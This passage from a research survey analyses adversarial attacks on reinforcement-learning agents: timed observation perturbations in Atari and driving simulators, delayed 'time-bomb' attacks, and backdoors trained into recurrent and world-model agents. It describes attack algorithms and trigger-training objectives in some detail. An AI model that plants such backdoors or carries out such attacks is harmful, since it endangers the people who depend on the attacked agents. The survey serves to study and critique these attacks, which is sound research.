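All of these victims took the last four screens as input and had no recurrent memory. A perturbed screen could therefore directly affect only four decisions, and any later damage must have come through the environment pathway. For example, an agent that misses the ball loses the point however accurate its next observations are.

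### Steering an agent to a chosen state

Lin and colleagues also tried to lead the agent to a particular screen H steps ahead. They trained a network to predict the screen that would follow a sequence of actions. Their attack samples 2,000 sequences, keeps the 400 that end closest to the target, samples new sequences resembling those, and repeats. It then alters the current frame so that the agent takes the first action of the best sequence. After the agent moves, the search runs again from the new screen.

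To create targets, the researchers saved the game, took H random actions and recorded the resulting screen. They then restored the saved game and launched the attack. For H below 40, the agent ended up close enough to the target in more than 70 percent of trials in MsPacman, Pong and Qbert. The attack did worse in Seaquest and ChopperCommand, where several randomly moving enemies made the predictions less accurate.

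This attack alters a frame before every move, so leading the agent to a screen 20 steps ahead takes about 20 altered frames. It shows that an attacker can make the effects of wrong moves add up in the environment, but it does not test what happens once the observations are clean again.

### Choosing moments by their predicted damage

An agent can have a strong preference at a moment when a mistake would do little lasting harm. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2020) observed this in TORCS, a car-racing simulator, in *Stealthy and Efficient Adversarial Attacks against Deep Reinforcement Learning*. The preference rule tended to select a straight stretch of road, where the agent was earning a lot of reward, although the car was less stable and in more danger near a corner.

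They therefore compared candidate attacks by the damage each would cause a few steps later. Their critical point attack uses a learned model of the environment and works as follows at each step t:

1. Predict the state at step t + M if nobody interferes.
2. For every possible sequence of N wrong actions, predict the state at step t + M if the agent takes those actions and then behaves normally.
3. Score the danger of each predicted state with a function T, which the attacker defines for the task.
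4. Attack if the difference D = |T(s′_{t+M}) − T(s_{t+M})| exceeds a threshold Δ, where s′ is the state after the wrong actions and s is the state without them.

In TORCS, T was the car's distance from the centre of the road. The attacker considered one wrong action (N = 1), tried 200 steering angles and looked three steps ahead (M = 3). In one example, the model predicted that no angle at step 36 would do enough damage, so the attacker waited. At step 64, it predicted that one angle would put the car in serious danger by step 67, and the attacker altered the observation at that step. When the researchers checked such predictions in the simulator, the method identified the critical moments with 81.5 percent accuracy. With a well-chosen threshold, one altered step usually led to a collision or loss of control.

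Defining T requires knowledge of the task. To avoid this, they also used reinforcement learning to train an adversary, which they call an antagonist. Its reward is the negative of the victim's reward. At each step, it decides whether to attack and which wrong action to induce, and the total number of attacks is capped.

The table shows how many altered steps each method needed. DDPG and PPO are training methods, and the last four environments are control tasks in the physics simulator MuJoCo. A dash means the paper gives no result.

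| Environment | Victim | Critical point attack | Antagonist | Preference rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TORCS | DDPG, sensor readings | 1 | – | about 80 |
| Pong | A3C, last four screens | 2 | 3 | 6 |
| Breakout | A3C, last four screens | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| Hopper | PPO | – | 1 | – |
| InvertedPendulum | PPO | – | 2 | – |
| Walker2d | PPO | – | 3 | – |
| HalfCheetah | PPO | – | 5 | – |

Some of these comparisons are less striking than they look. The preference rule needs a list of separate actions, so for TORCS the researchers tested it on a different agent, trained with A3C to choose among seven steering positions. The figures of 80 and 1 therefore come from different agents. The Atari counts are for losing one ball, not a whole game. Kos and Song's attack used 120 frames per game, or about six per point if the agent lost 21 points in a row, so two or three is a modest improvement.

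The TORCS result is the clearest case of lasting harm from one altered observation, and the environment pathway explains it fully. The agent gave the wrong steering command on the altered reading itself, and three steps later the car was in danger. One bad command can send a car off the road without any corrupted memory, and Sun and colleagues describe no recurrent memory in any of the agents they attacked. Hopper, a one-legged robot, can likewise lose its balance after one wrong movement.

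The search would also have missed most memory failures if the attacked agents had been recurrent. It measures the damage from a wrong action at the altered step, so a frame that leaves the current action unchanged, like the misread sign at the hospital gate, scores zero. Finding such a frame requires an attack that targets a later action.

### Learned timing in driving

*Less is More* (Fan, Lei and colleagues, 2024) developed the trained adversary further, attacking driving policies that had to turn left across traffic in the simulator SUMO. At each step, the adversary received the car's observation, the action the car was about to take and the number of attacks remaining. In most cases, it caused collisions in more than 90 percent of runs by altering the observation at about three steps. The turn is dangerous only for the few seconds when the car crosses the intersection, so attacks made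 earlier or later would be wasted.

Fan and colleagues ended each training episode as soon as the adversary had used its last attack, because the remaining steps would have taught it little about when to attack. An adversary trained this way has little chance to learn attacks whose harm appears only after the last altered frame.

A tight budget also makes the adversary hard to train, because it gets few chances to try an attack and learn from the result. In *Sharpening the Spear*, Fan, Lei and Chang (2025) first trained a network to imitate successful attacks by earlier adversaries. They then penalized the new adversary for departing from that network's choices, and relaxed the penalty as the adversary improved. This produced more collisions within the same budget and made training more stable. Both driving papers write the car's action as a function of its current observation alone, so their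 analysis leaves out the memory pathway.

### Limits of timing

Careful timing helps an attacker only if some moments are much more dangerous than others. *Inverting Self-Triggered Control* (2026) is a useful comparison, although its attacker jams signals instead of altering observations and its victim is a simple linear controller. On two standard balancing tasks, Pendulum and CartPole, a trained adversary began jamming at the first step of every episode. It needed 34 and 35 steps of jamming, respectively, to crash 95 percent of episodes, while an attacker that always started at once needed 30 in both tasks. Timing did help against a simulated quadrotor drone, where the trained adversary waited a step, often split its jamming into separate blocks, and needed 31 steps, compared with more than 80 for the immediate attacker.

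Critical moments can also be hard to find. In *Advantage-based Temporal Attack in Reinforcement Learning*, He, Yu and colleagues (2026) compared older attacks on a DQN agent playing the Atari game Breakout. The agent scored about 356 without interference, 34 under FGSM on every frame, 31 under a frame-skipping attack and 58 under the preference rule. The researchers attribute the preference rule's weaker effect to the difficulty of locating critical states. Their own method, which alters every step and fits each perturbation to the earlier ones, reduced the score to 7.

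When the attacker could not access the agent's weights and had to design perturbations on a substitute agent, the preference rule became the strongest of these three older attacks. The agent scored 68 points under the preference rule, 88 under frame skipping and 118 under FGSM on every frame. These scores are not adjusted for the number of frames each attack altered, so the preference rule may have done more damage per frame even in the first test.

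Schott, Gherbi and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning*, trained more robust agents by weakening the attack at critical moments. In their example, an agent on open ground can recover from a badly corrupted observation, but one on a narrow bridge may fall, and if it falls every time it learns nothing. The method aims to let the best possible agent still achieve a share α of the gap between its worst-case and normal returns. With intermediate values of α, the trained agents withstood a wide range of attack strengths and still performed well without attacks.

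Their analysis assumes that every clean observation fully identifies the state of the environment. Under this assumption, an agent can correct its course from the next clean observation, provided the environment still allows it. The delivery robot's observations don't meet this assumption, because the sign at the gate is out of view by the time the robot reaches the fork.

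## One altered frame that changes a chosen later action

The attacks described so far perturbed each frame to change the agent's action on that frame. In *Blackbox Attacks on Reinforcement Learning Agents Using Approximated Temporal Information*, Zhao, Shumailov and colleagues (2019) targeted a later action instead. Their "time-bomb" attack alters one frame at step t, leaves every later observation clean and tries to change the action at step t + n, for delays n of up to nine steps. They give the example of an attacker who wants a truck full of explosive fuel to crash after five seconds, so that the attacker can get away first.

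### Predicting the next ten actions

The attacker in this work doesn't know the agent's weights, network structure or training method, and can't use its training environment. Researchers call this a black-box attack. The attacker can only watch the trained agent play and alter what it observes. Without the agent's weights there are no gradients to compute, so Zhao and colleagues trained a second network to imitate the agent:

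(a_t, a_{t+1}, …, a_{t+9}) ≈ f(past actions, past observations, x_t)

This predictor has one branch each for past actions, past observations and the current frame. Only the first two contain LSTMs. The network adds the three outputs and turns the sum into a prediction for each of the next ten steps. The researchers trained it on 500 recorded episodes. To choose the history length, they briefly trained a version for each length up to 50 steps and kept the most accurate.

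The ten-step predictions matched a DQN agent's actions 97 percent of the time in Pong, 83 percent in the pole-balancing task Cartpole and 82 percent in Space Invaders.

To attack step t + n, the attacker computes how the prediction for that step changes with each pixel of x_t. The attacker then uses FGSM or PGD to alter x_t so that the prediction changes, leaving the recorded past as it was, and shows the altered frame to the real agent.

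However, a frame can predict a later action without causing it. In Pong, the predictor might learn that when the ball is high on the screen, the paddle will probably be moving up eight steps later. A perturbation that makes the ball look lower would then change the prediction. But eight steps later the agent receives a clean frame showing the ball's true position, so its action will differ only if something has carried the error forward.

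### Success rates by delay

For the delayed attack, the predictor imitated a DQN agent, but the victims were two other agents. One was trained with A2C, a close relative of A3C, and the other with Rainbow, which adds several improvements to DQN. Zhao and colleagues report how often the action at the chosen step changed, in percent, with ε = 0.3 and each figure averaged over 20 runs:

| Game, victim, attack | n = 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
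|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong, A2C, PGD | 68 | 64 | 50 | 76 | 72 | 57 | 69 | 62 | 70 | 64 |
| Pong, A2C, FGSM | 61 | 52 | 62 | 57 | 63 | 70 | 66 | 66 | 65 | 56 |
| Pong, Rainbow, PGD | 62 | 8 | 12 | 14 | 6 | 8 | 16 | 16 | 28 | 18 |
| Pong, Rainbow, FGSM | 57 | 14 | 18 | 16 | 12 | 22 | 10 | 14 | 10 | 26 |
| Space Invaders, A2C, PGD | 70 | 83 | 85 | 83 | 85 | 83 | 85 | 89 | 81 | 79 |
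| Space Invaders, A2C, FGSM | 89 | 79 | 83 | 81 | 77 | 77 | 77 | 80 | 78 | 77 |
| Space Invaders, Rainbow, PGD | 93 | 89 | 79 | 48 | 58 | 78 | 81 | 72 | 76 | 82 |
| Space Invaders, Rainbow, FGSM | 57 | 4 | 8 | 12 | 10 | 8 | 4 | 4 | 16 | 12 |

The 93 percent rate that the paper highlights is for a delay of zero, which is an ordinary attack on the current action. The highest rate for a later action is 89 percent. Against Rainbow, the delayed attack worked well only in Space Invaders, and only with PGD. In Pong, both methods usually changed Rainbow's current action but seldom changed a later one.

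The A2C rates hardly depend on the delay. In Space Invaders under PGD, they average 84 percent both for delays of one to three steps and for delays of four to nine. If the agent had been gradually forgetting the altered frame, the rates should have fallen as the delay grew. The table gives no measure of spread, so the jumps between neighbouring delays, such as from 50 to 76 percent, may be noise.

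### How large the budget was

On the usual pixel scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white), a budget of 0.3 lets the attacker change every pixel by up to 30% of the full range. *Who Is the Strongest Enemy* (2021) tests attacks on Atari agents with budgets between 0.0002 and 0.005, though its attacks alter every frame. *Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes even 15/255, or about 0.06, as relatively large and notes that the noise is easy to see in a driving image.

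How much a change of 0.3 obscures an image depends on the image. According to *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), a guide to testing such attacks, people can often still read handwritten digits at 0.3, while most of the small photographs in a standard test set become unrecognizable at 0.2. Atari screens are probably more like the digits, since they show simple shapes on a plain background.

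Zhao and colleagues also report that with budgets above 0.7, the attack succeeded more than 70 percent of the time against every agent in every game. A budget of 0.5 is already enough to turn any image solid grey, and 0.7 is enough to make black areas lighter than white ones. An agent that receives such a frame effectively cannot see the game for one step, so its behavior would very likely change.

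The paper shows one altered Pong frame that triggered a later action even though no pixel changed by more than 0.01. People would not notice that change, but the paper gives no success rates for changes that small.

### A changed action and a failure

The table counts an attack as successful if the action at step t + n is different. This is much weaker than causing an outcome like the exploding truck, because the attacker doesn't choose the new action and many changes of action are harmless. In Pong, two of the agent's six actions move the paddle up and two move it down, so the action can change without changing how the paddle moves.

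Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that sending the agent along a different path often does little harm to its score. In another experiment, on Cartpole, they perturbed every step once the predictor had enough history. FGSM and PGD changed the agent's actions more often than random noise of the same size did, but the noise lowered the score by about as much, so the number of changed actions is a poor guide to how much the score falls.

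It is also unclear whether the effect was delayed. A real time bomb does nothing until the chosen moment. The researchers did not require the agent to act normally before step t + n, and by their own account the altered frame puts the agent on a completely different path. A frame aimed at step t + 8 might have changed the action at step t and most of the actions after it. The researchers would have to report what happened at the other steps to show that the attacker can choose the moment.

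### The missing noise control

Random noise lowered scores about as well as FGSM and PGD in all three games, and Zhao and colleagues criticize earlier work for leaving out this comparison. Their finding applies to attackers who must design their attacks using an imitation of the agent. An attacker with access to the agent's weights can do far more damage than random noise. In *Who Is the Strongest Enemy*, with an attack budget of 0.0002, a DQN agent playing Pong kept its perfect score of 21 under random noise but fell to −21, the worst possible score, under the strongest attack.

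Zhao and colleagues report no random-noise results for the time-bomb attack, so they do not show how often noise would change the same later actions. They still conclude that the only advantage their attacks have over random noise is that they can trigger misbehaviour at a specific time.

The researchers also don't report a comparison of two clean runs, an omission that matters most for A2C. If an A2C agent samples its actions from its network's probabilities, two runs can differ without any attack. The researchers say they turned random exploration off, but they don't say whether A2C then always took its most probable action. They built their agents with RLlib, a software library. In its documentation, Ray warns that the best policy for this type of agent may be random, and that turning exploration off means not using that policy.

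A rough calculation suggests that the A2C rates might be weak evidence of targeting. Space Invaders also has six actions, so two unrelated runs that each used all six equally often would differ at five steps out of six, or 83 percent. The attack's rates for delays of one to nine steps averaged 84 percent with PGD and 79 percent with FGSM. A real agent doesn't use its actions equally often, so the match may be a coincidence. But the figures are what one would expect if the runs had simply diverged, whichever step the attacker targeted.

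The Rainbow results are better evidence because FGSM happens to serve as a control, with perturbations at least as large as those of PGD. In Space Invaders, FGSM changed Rainbow's later actions only 9 percent of the time on average, compared with 74 percent for PGD. Neither the size of the perturbation nor ordinary variation between runs can easily explain that difference. The content of the altered frame evidently mattered, although this doesn't show that the attacker could choose when the agent would go wrong.

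### Whether the victims had a memory

The victims were standard Atari agents, and the only history the paper mentions for them is stacked frames or actions. The paper's LSTMs are part of the attacker's predictor, so they do not show that the victims were recurrent.

Most likely, none of the victims had a recurrent memory, though the paper does not describe their networks in full. A recurrent A2C agent is possible because RLlib offers an LSTM as an option. However, Ray's *Models, Preprocessors, and Action Distributions*, which covers a later version of the library, lists the defaults as a stack of four frames and no LSTM.

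With a four-frame stack, the altered frame is no longer in the agent's input by step t + 4, so any effect from then on must come through the environment. This applies to six of the ten delays in the table. If the researchers altered the finished stack instead of a single frame before stacking, the change directly affected only one decision, and the effects at every delay of one step or more came through the environment.

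In Space Invaders, one wrong action could cause this by moving the cannon or wasting a shot. An invader then survives that would otherwise have been hit, and the screen is different from then on. In Pong, a paddle that keeps following the ball may soon return to where it would have been anyway, which could be why Rainbow's later actions changed so rarely there. The researchers also attribute the difference between the games to their physics.

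### What a test of memory would need

A more recent experiment included several controls that the time-bomb test lacked. In *Beyond Patch Removal*, Wu, Guo and colleagues (2026) attacked OpenVLA-OFT, a network that turns camera images and written instructions into robot movements. They placed a small adversarial patch in the images, removed it after a set time and let the robot try to finish its task. They compared the outcome with runs that used a random patch and runs that added errors of the same size directly to the robot's movements, either in random directions or always in the same direction.

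After about two seconds of attack, the robot could still complete 36.2 percent of one set of long tasks, compared with 95.7 percent after the random patch, 89.9 percent after errors in random directions and 87.0 percent after errors in a constant direction. Wu and colleagues measured failure directly and showed that neither a blocked view nor the size of the errors explained it. They attribute the lasting harm to the environment pathway, because the attack left the robot and the objects around it in harmful positions. The patch stayed in view for several decisions, so this was not a test of one altered frame.

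They also checked that a restored run repeated the original exactly. At first it didn't, because the simulator's standard save file left out details such as the last command to the robot's gripper. Without this check, an experimenter could mistake differences caused by an incomplete save for a lasting effect of the attack.

To show a memory effect, the time-bomb test would need a victim with a known LSTM or GRU, and ideally a second victim that has only a frame stack. It would also need an attack designed to stay hidden until the chosen step. As long as the agent's actions don't change, neither do the frames that follow, so an attacker who knows the weights can work from a recording. The attacker keeps frames x_{t+1} to x_{t+n} fixed and looks for the perturbation δ of x_t, within the budget, that maximises

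D_n(δ) − λ [D_0(δ) + D_1(δ) + … + D_{n−1}(δ)]

where D_k(δ) is the change in the agent's action probabilities at step t + k, and λ sets the penalty for changes that come too early. For an agent with only a four-frame stack, D_n is zero whenever n is 4 or more, so this search can succeed at such delays only against an agent with a longer memory.

The experimenter would then try the altered frame in paired runs of the live game. If the actions first differ at step t + n, memory carried the error, and swapping the two runs' hidden states just before that step should confirm it. To test whether the attacker controlled the timing, the experimenter would compare the result with random noise of the same size and with perturbations aimed at other steps. Because a changed action may be harmless, the experimenter would also have to count the points or lives the agent lost afterwards.

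## Agents trained to remember a trigger

Several groups have studied agents that are known to have an LSTM or a GRU and that misbehave long after a brief cue. In these backdoor or trojan attacks, the researchers tampered with training so that each agent behaves normally until a chosen pattern, the trigger, appears, and then acts as an attacker wants. The experiments show that a recurrent memory can hold a brief cue when training rewards the agent for holding it, but they don't show that an ordinary agent would react to a false observation this way, because ordinary training gives it no reason to remember a meaningless pattern.

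The line between tampered and ordinary models is slightly blurred. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the final report of a US intelligence research programme, describes "natural" trojans, which arise without tampering when models learn misleading shortcuts from their training data. The report's example, an image model that associates cows with grass, does not involve memory.

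### A one-step trigger in a grid world

In *Design of intentional backdoors in sequential models*, Yang, Iyer and colleagues (2019) trained an LSTM agent to cross a square grid without falling into holes, whose positions changed between episodes. The agent started at the bottom and could see only the three-by-three block of squares around it. The user wanted it to reach a destination at the top right, while the attacker wanted it to reach one at the top left.

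In some training episodes, a coloured patch appeared in the agent's observation at one randomly chosen step. The agent earned a reward for reaching the user's destination before the patch appeared, and only for reaching the attacker's destination afterwards. A single LSTM therefore had to learn two policies and when to switch between them.

The main agent trained on a 17 by 17 grid with 30 holes. The table shows how often this agent and an untampered one reached the correct destination on other grids, as a percentage of 1,000 trials. In trials with the trigger, the attacker's destination counts as correct.

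| Grid | Holes | Untampered, no trigger | Tampered, no trigger | Tampered, trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 × 7 | 7 | 92.8 | 94.6 | 54.9 |
| 11 × 11 | 22 | 85.6 | 93.9 | 70.1 |
| 15 × 15 | 15 | 98.6 | 95.9 | 97.6 |
| 19 × 19 | 19 | 99.5 | 96.2 | 99.4 |
| 23 × 23 | 0 | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| 23 × 23 | 23 | 99.4 | 88.5 | 99.3 |
| 27 × 27 | 27 | 99.8 | 79.5 | 99.6 |

On the larger grids, the switch nearly always lasted until the agent arrived, but it often failed on the smallest. Yang and colleagues suggest this was because the LSTM's cells had not yet settled when the trigger appeared.

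They write that one frame could permanently change how a vehicle behaves, but their test covers a much shorter time. Crossing the largest grid takes at least 26 moves if the agent moves one square per step. An agent that receives the trigger at step 12 must therefore remember it for at least 14 more steps, and somewhat longer if it has to go around holes.

### What the LSTM's units showed

An agent that has already moved left is in a different part of the grid, so its position could account for some of the effect. To examine the role of memory, Yang and colleagues ran the tampered agent and an untampered one 350 times each, with and without a trigger at step 12, and recorded the cell and hidden states.

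Some units reacted sharply to the trigger and soon returned to normal, and others hardly reacted. A third group, found only in the tampered agent, moved to a new level and stayed there for a long time. These units behaved more like a switch than a fading trace, as a GRU unit with two resting values does.

The researchers then changed the values of some of these switch-like units by hand while the agent was walking. The agent still avoided the holes but headed for the other destination, and the edit worked in both directions. This is strong evidence for the memory pathway, because the edit changed the agent's goal without changing anything in the grid. The researchers don't report how many units they edited or how often the edit worked.

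Yang and colleagues point out that an attacker could also train an agent to behave normally after the trigger and change course only at a later, critical decision. They compare this delay to the incubation period of a virus, but they did not test such an attack.

### Switching without a trigger

On the 23 by 23 grid without holes, the tampered agent went to the attacker's destination even though no trigger had appeared. All 1,000 trials were identical because there were no holes to vary, so the zero in the table represents one failure repeated 1,000 times. Between steps 23 and 30 of that run, the switch-like units drifted out of their normal range, although every observation was accurate. In a run with the trigger, by contrast, one of these units suddenly fell back at about step 20, and the agent failed to reach the attacker's destination.

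Yang and colleagues suspect that an unfamiliar sequence of observations opened an input gate or closed a forget gate in the units that stored the goal. Most of these accidents happened on grids quite unlike the training grid, and the researchers expect that more varied training would make such accidents rarer.

These accidents are more relevant to ordinary agents than the trigger is. An untampered agent may also need to remember a goal for a long time, as the delivery robot does with "east", and an unusual sequence of observations could then change that goal. Yang and colleagues found no switch-like units in their untampered agent, but they expect that some tasks would require them, such as making a long U-turn to get out of a dead end.

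### Network size and planned durations

Yang and colleagues describe network size as a difficulty but report little about it. They succeeded with most of the network designs they tried. The tampered agents took longer to train and seemed to use more units to store information.

In *A Temporal-Pattern Backdoor Attack to Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2022) trained an LSTM agent to assign computing jobs to ten virtual machines. The trigger is a pattern across four to six consecutive observations, so the agent needs memory even to recognise it. After the trigger, they replaced the reward r with 1 − r for a fixed number of steps and then restored it. The agent therefore had to learn when to stop misbehaving as well as when to start. For planned durations of three to seven steps, the actual duration of the misbehaviour matched the plan by 93 to 100 percent on average.

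In their main tests, they kept both the trigger and the misbehaviour to ten steps or fewer, because they expected an LSTM to need more units and longer training to remember further back. With their most complicated trigger, the agent learned more easily when they doubled either the number of units or the number of LSTM layers, and adding layers helped more. In a further test, they extended the misbehaviour to 42 steps. These results concern how hard it is to train a memory of a given duration, not how long an accidental disturbance would last.

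Some of the harm in this system came through the environment, because badly assigned jobs piled up in queues. When two triggers came close together, the second caused longer delays because the machines had not yet cleared the backlog from the first.

The environment matters even more in *A Spatiotemporal Stealthy Backdoor Attack against Cooperative Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024). Yu, Yan and Liu tampered with one GRU agent in a team of eight playing a combat scenario in the video game StarCraft. The trigger is an enemy unit stepping back and forth at certain distances for five steps. Training had rewarded the agent for harming its team during the 20 steps after the trigger. The team's win rate fell from about 96 percent to below 10 percent. In one recorded game, the agent walked away from the fight and drew some teammates out of position, and the enemy killed them all. The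 agent needed to remember the trigger for only 20 steps because the lost soldiers did not come back.

### An opponent's movements as the trigger

*BACKDOORL* (Wang, Javed and colleagues, 2021) also used another player's behaviour as the trigger, in four simulated two-player games. In Run to Goal, the first player across its finish line wins. In You Shall Not Pass, one player tries to get past the other, and in Sumo each tries to make the other fall. The victims have a two-layer LSTM. The opponent triggers the attack by standing still for a while, usually at the start of the game but about 60 steps in for Sumo. None of the victim's observations are false.

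Wang and colleagues assumed that an LSTM's memory fades and lasts hundreds of steps at most, so they wanted the victim to lose before it forgot the trigger. They trained a policy to lose quickly by reversing its reward and adding a penalty for every step. They then trained the LSTM to imitate a normal player until the trigger appeared and the losing policy afterwards.

The table compares how many steps the losing policy and an idle agent took to lose, and shows how often the final victim won.

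| Game and body type | Steps to lose, losing policy | Steps to lose, idle agent | Wins without trigger | Wins with trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run to Goal, four-legged | 223 | 266 | 49.9% | 23.8% |
| Run to Goal, human-like | 54 | 110 | 47.1% | 9.9% |
| You Shall Not Pass, human-like | 63 | 72 | 49.9% | 17.0% |
| Sumo, human-like | 40 | 61 | 28.1% | 10.9% |

The trigger lowered the victim's win rate by 17 to 37 percentage points. The largest drop was in the human-like version of Run to Goal and came from ties, which rose from 0.7 to 69.3 percent. The victim's losses also fell, from 52.2 to 20.8 percent.

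In a separate test, the opponent stood still for 5 to 100 steps. Short triggers had the least effect in the four-legged game, which also takes the longest to lose. The victim won 40.9 percent of those games after a 5-step trigger, 31.7 percent after 10 steps, 16.5 percent after 30 and 5.0 percent after 100. In You Shall Not Pass, the win rate fell to 27.8 percent after 5 steps and to zero after 30.

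A fading memory would produce this pattern, but other causes might too. A longer trigger is easier to recognise, and an opponent that stands still for 100 steps changes the game. Wang and colleagues report no test of an untampered player against such an opponent, although standing still would normally handicap the opponent. The number of steps to failure also overstates how long the player had to remember the trigger, because a two-legged player that has fallen over can lose without remembering it.

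### An object that steers Dreamer agents

The most detailed measurements of persistence come from Huang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *TrojanWorld*. They attacked three agents that use a learned predictive model of their environment. DreamerV3 and R2-Dreamer, a related agent that learns without reconstructing images, both have a recurrent state. TD-MPC2 instead plans its next move from a short window of recent observations. They altered only each agent's predictive model, not the part that chooses actions.

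The trigger is a magenta sphere that the simulator draws in the scene. It touches nothing, so it changes the agent's images but not the physics. It usually appears halfway through the episode and stays for 16 percent of the episode's length. In Finger Spin, a task in which a simulated finger spins an object, the sphere stays for 80 consecutive decisions, so it alters far more than a single frame.

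The attacker wants every component of the agent's action to equal 0.5. Huang and colleagues measure how far the agent is from this target action a† with the error

E_t = ‖a_t − a†‖ / √d

where d is the number of components. An exact match gives 0. An agent that outputs 0 in every component has an error of 0.5, and one that outputs −0.5 has an error of 1. The exposure error, which they call Win-E, averages E_t over the steps on which the sphere is visible. The post-removal error, Post-E, averages it over the same number of steps after the sphere disappears.

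Their training adds three terms to the agent's ordinary objective. The first rewards the target action while the sphere is visible, and the second keeps behaviour normal in episodes without the sphere. The third, the persistence term, rewards the target action after the sphere has gone, for up to eight steps in the two Dreamer agents and up to two in TD-MPC2.

### How much persistence came from training

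Huang and colleagues removed each term in turn and retrained DreamerV3 on two tasks. The second task, Drawer Open, requires a robot arm to open a drawer.

| Task | DreamerV3 version | Exposure error | Post-removal error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finger Spin | Untampered | 0.9230 | 0.9270 |
| Finger Spin | Tampered, no persistence term | 0.0183 | 0.7992 |
| Finger Spin | Tampered, all terms | 0.0170 | 0.0078 |
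| Drawer Open | Untampered | 0.9229 | 0.8877 |
| Drawer Open | Tampered, no persistence term | 0.3187 | 0.6092 |
| Drawer Open | Tampered, all terms | 0.2847 | 0.2688 |

In Finger Spin, the persistence term hardly changed the error while the sphere was visible, but it accounted for nearly all of the reduction in error after the sphere was removed. Without the term, the average post-removal error was only 0.13 below the untampered agent's, roughly what it would be if the agent had stayed on the target action for 11 of the 80 steps and then behaved normally.

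The agent's scores fit this interpretation. With all terms, the trigger reduced its return by 50.2 percent, about as much as if it had earned nothing in the second half of the episode. Without the persistence term, the reduction was 21.3 percent, slightly more than the 16 percent of the episode for which the sphere was visible.

The result for Drawer Open is less clear. Without the persistence term, the post-removal error still fell by 0.28, or 45 percent of the reduction with all terms. Some of this reduction could come from untrained persistence in the recurrent state, and some from the arm having moved to the wrong place. In both tasks, more than half of the measured persistence depended on training for it.

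Other backdoors without a persistence term also tend to fade quickly. Huang and colleagues adapted an earlier method, BEAT, to the same agents. On a set of tabletop tasks, R2-Dreamer with the BEAT backdoor had an error of 0.524 during exposure and 1.175 afterwards, about the same as the untampered agent's 1.165.

In *When the World Lies*, Riaño, Abad and colleagues (2026) tampered with a DreamerV3 model so that a simulated walker produced the attacker's action whenever a red patch was visible. When the patch disappeared, the walker's actions returned to normal. A second agent, which plans by search, also recovered after 100 steps of exposure and then completed its task every time. The walker may be weak evidence about recurrent memory, though, because it may have had little memory in which to keep the trigger. Riaño and colleagues write that it discards the world model at deployment and depends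 on its image encoder.

Huang and colleagues also tried to defend the tampered Finger Spin model. They removed 5 percent of its units, choosing ones that seemed inactive on normal data, and retrained the rest on clean experience. The exposure error stayed very low, at 0.025, but the post-removal error rose from 0.008 to 0.395. When they removed 15 percent, it rose to 0.534. The agent could evidently still recognise the sphere but had lost much of its ability to continue without it.

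### Beyond the eight trained steps

In Finger Spin, the agent stayed close to the target action for nearly all of the about 170 decisions that remained after the sphere disappeared, although the persistence term had covered only eight. Huang and colleagues measured this with the cosine between the agent's action and the target, which is 1 when the two point in the same direction and 0 when they are unrelated. The cosine averaged 0.948 over the rest of the Finger Spin episode and 1.000 in Key Turn, where a simulated hand turns a key.

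In two other DreamerV3 tasks, the effect weakened over time. After the trigger was removed, the average was 0.732 in Drawer Open and 0.704 in Push Red, where a robot has to press a button. In some other tasks, the same kind of training produced an effect that lasted to the end of the episode.

TD-MPC2 largely recovered after the sphere disappeared. Across two control tasks, including Finger Spin, its error averaged 0.217 while the sphere was visible and 0.866 afterwards, close to the untampered agent's 0.880. Once the sphere has left the short observation window, the agent's input contains no evidence of it. The same limit applies to *TrojanTO* (2025), an attack on sequence models that choose actions from a fixed window of past steps. The attack could train those models to repeat a target action for 15 steps after a trigger, but the effect could not outlast the window, which was shorter than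 20 steps in that example.

### When the sphere appears

Huang and colleagues also varied when the sphere appeared. "Early" is the first 16 percent of the episode, "middle" is the 16 percent starting at the midpoint, "late" is the last 16 percent, and "full" is the whole episode. The loss is the fall in return for Finger Spin and the fall in success rate for Drawer Open. Each row covers ten episodes, and a dash means no steps remained after the sphere disappeared.

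| Agent and task | Timing | Loss | Exposure error | Post-removal error | Cosine during | Cosine after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TD-MPC2, Finger Spin | Early | 17.28% | 0.1288 | 1.0320 | 0.8904 | −0.4149 |
| TD-MPC2, Finger Spin | Middle | 17.88% | 0.1445 | 0.9015 | 0.8581 | −0.1662 |
| TD-MPC2, Finger Spin | Late | 15.20% | 0.1674 | – | 0.8256 | – |
| TD-MPC2, Finger Spin | Full | 99.81% | 0.0505 | – | 0.9830 | – |
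| R2-Dreamer, Drawer Open | Early | 100% | 0.2515 | 0.2502 | 0.9460 | 0.9438 |
| R2-Dreamer, Drawer Open | Middle | 100% | 0.3170 | 0.2501 | 0.8516 | 0.9446 |
| R2-Dreamer, Drawer Open | Late | 75% | 0.3180 | – | 0.8617 | – |
| R2-Dreamer, Drawer Open | Full | 100% | 0.2503 | – | 0.9456 | – |

TD-MPC2 lost between 15 and 18 percent of its return when the sphere was visible for 16 percent of the episode, regardless of when it appeared. The agent seems to have lost reward while the sphere was visible and little afterwards. It lost almost all of its return when the sphere stayed for the whole episode, so a weak attack doesn't explain its recovery in the other rows.

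For R2-Dreamer, the early row is the most informative. The sphere disappeared with 84 percent of the episode left, yet the robot never opened the drawer. In the late row, the success rate fell by 75 percent even though no time remained after the exposure, so failure alone does not establish persistence.

R2-Dreamer's errors also suggest that the robot had settled on one fixed command and repeated it whether or not the sphere was there. The robot's actions in this task have four components. If three of them equal 0.5 and the fourth equals 1, the error is 0.25 and the cosine is about 0.945. The early and middle rows show almost exactly these values after the sphere is removed, and the full row shows them while the sphere is visible.

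Huang and colleagues attribute the contrast between the agents to memory. The table alone can't establish this, because it compares different agents on different tasks, and the persistence term covered eight steps for one and two for the other. Finger Spin allows a fairer comparison, because the ablation tested DreamerV3 on the same task with the sphere at the midpoint. DreamerV3's post-removal error was 0.0078 and TD-MPC2's was 0.9015. However, the agents were still trained differently, and TD-MPC2 plans while DreamerV3 acts directly on its recurrent state.

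### Memory or a trapped situation

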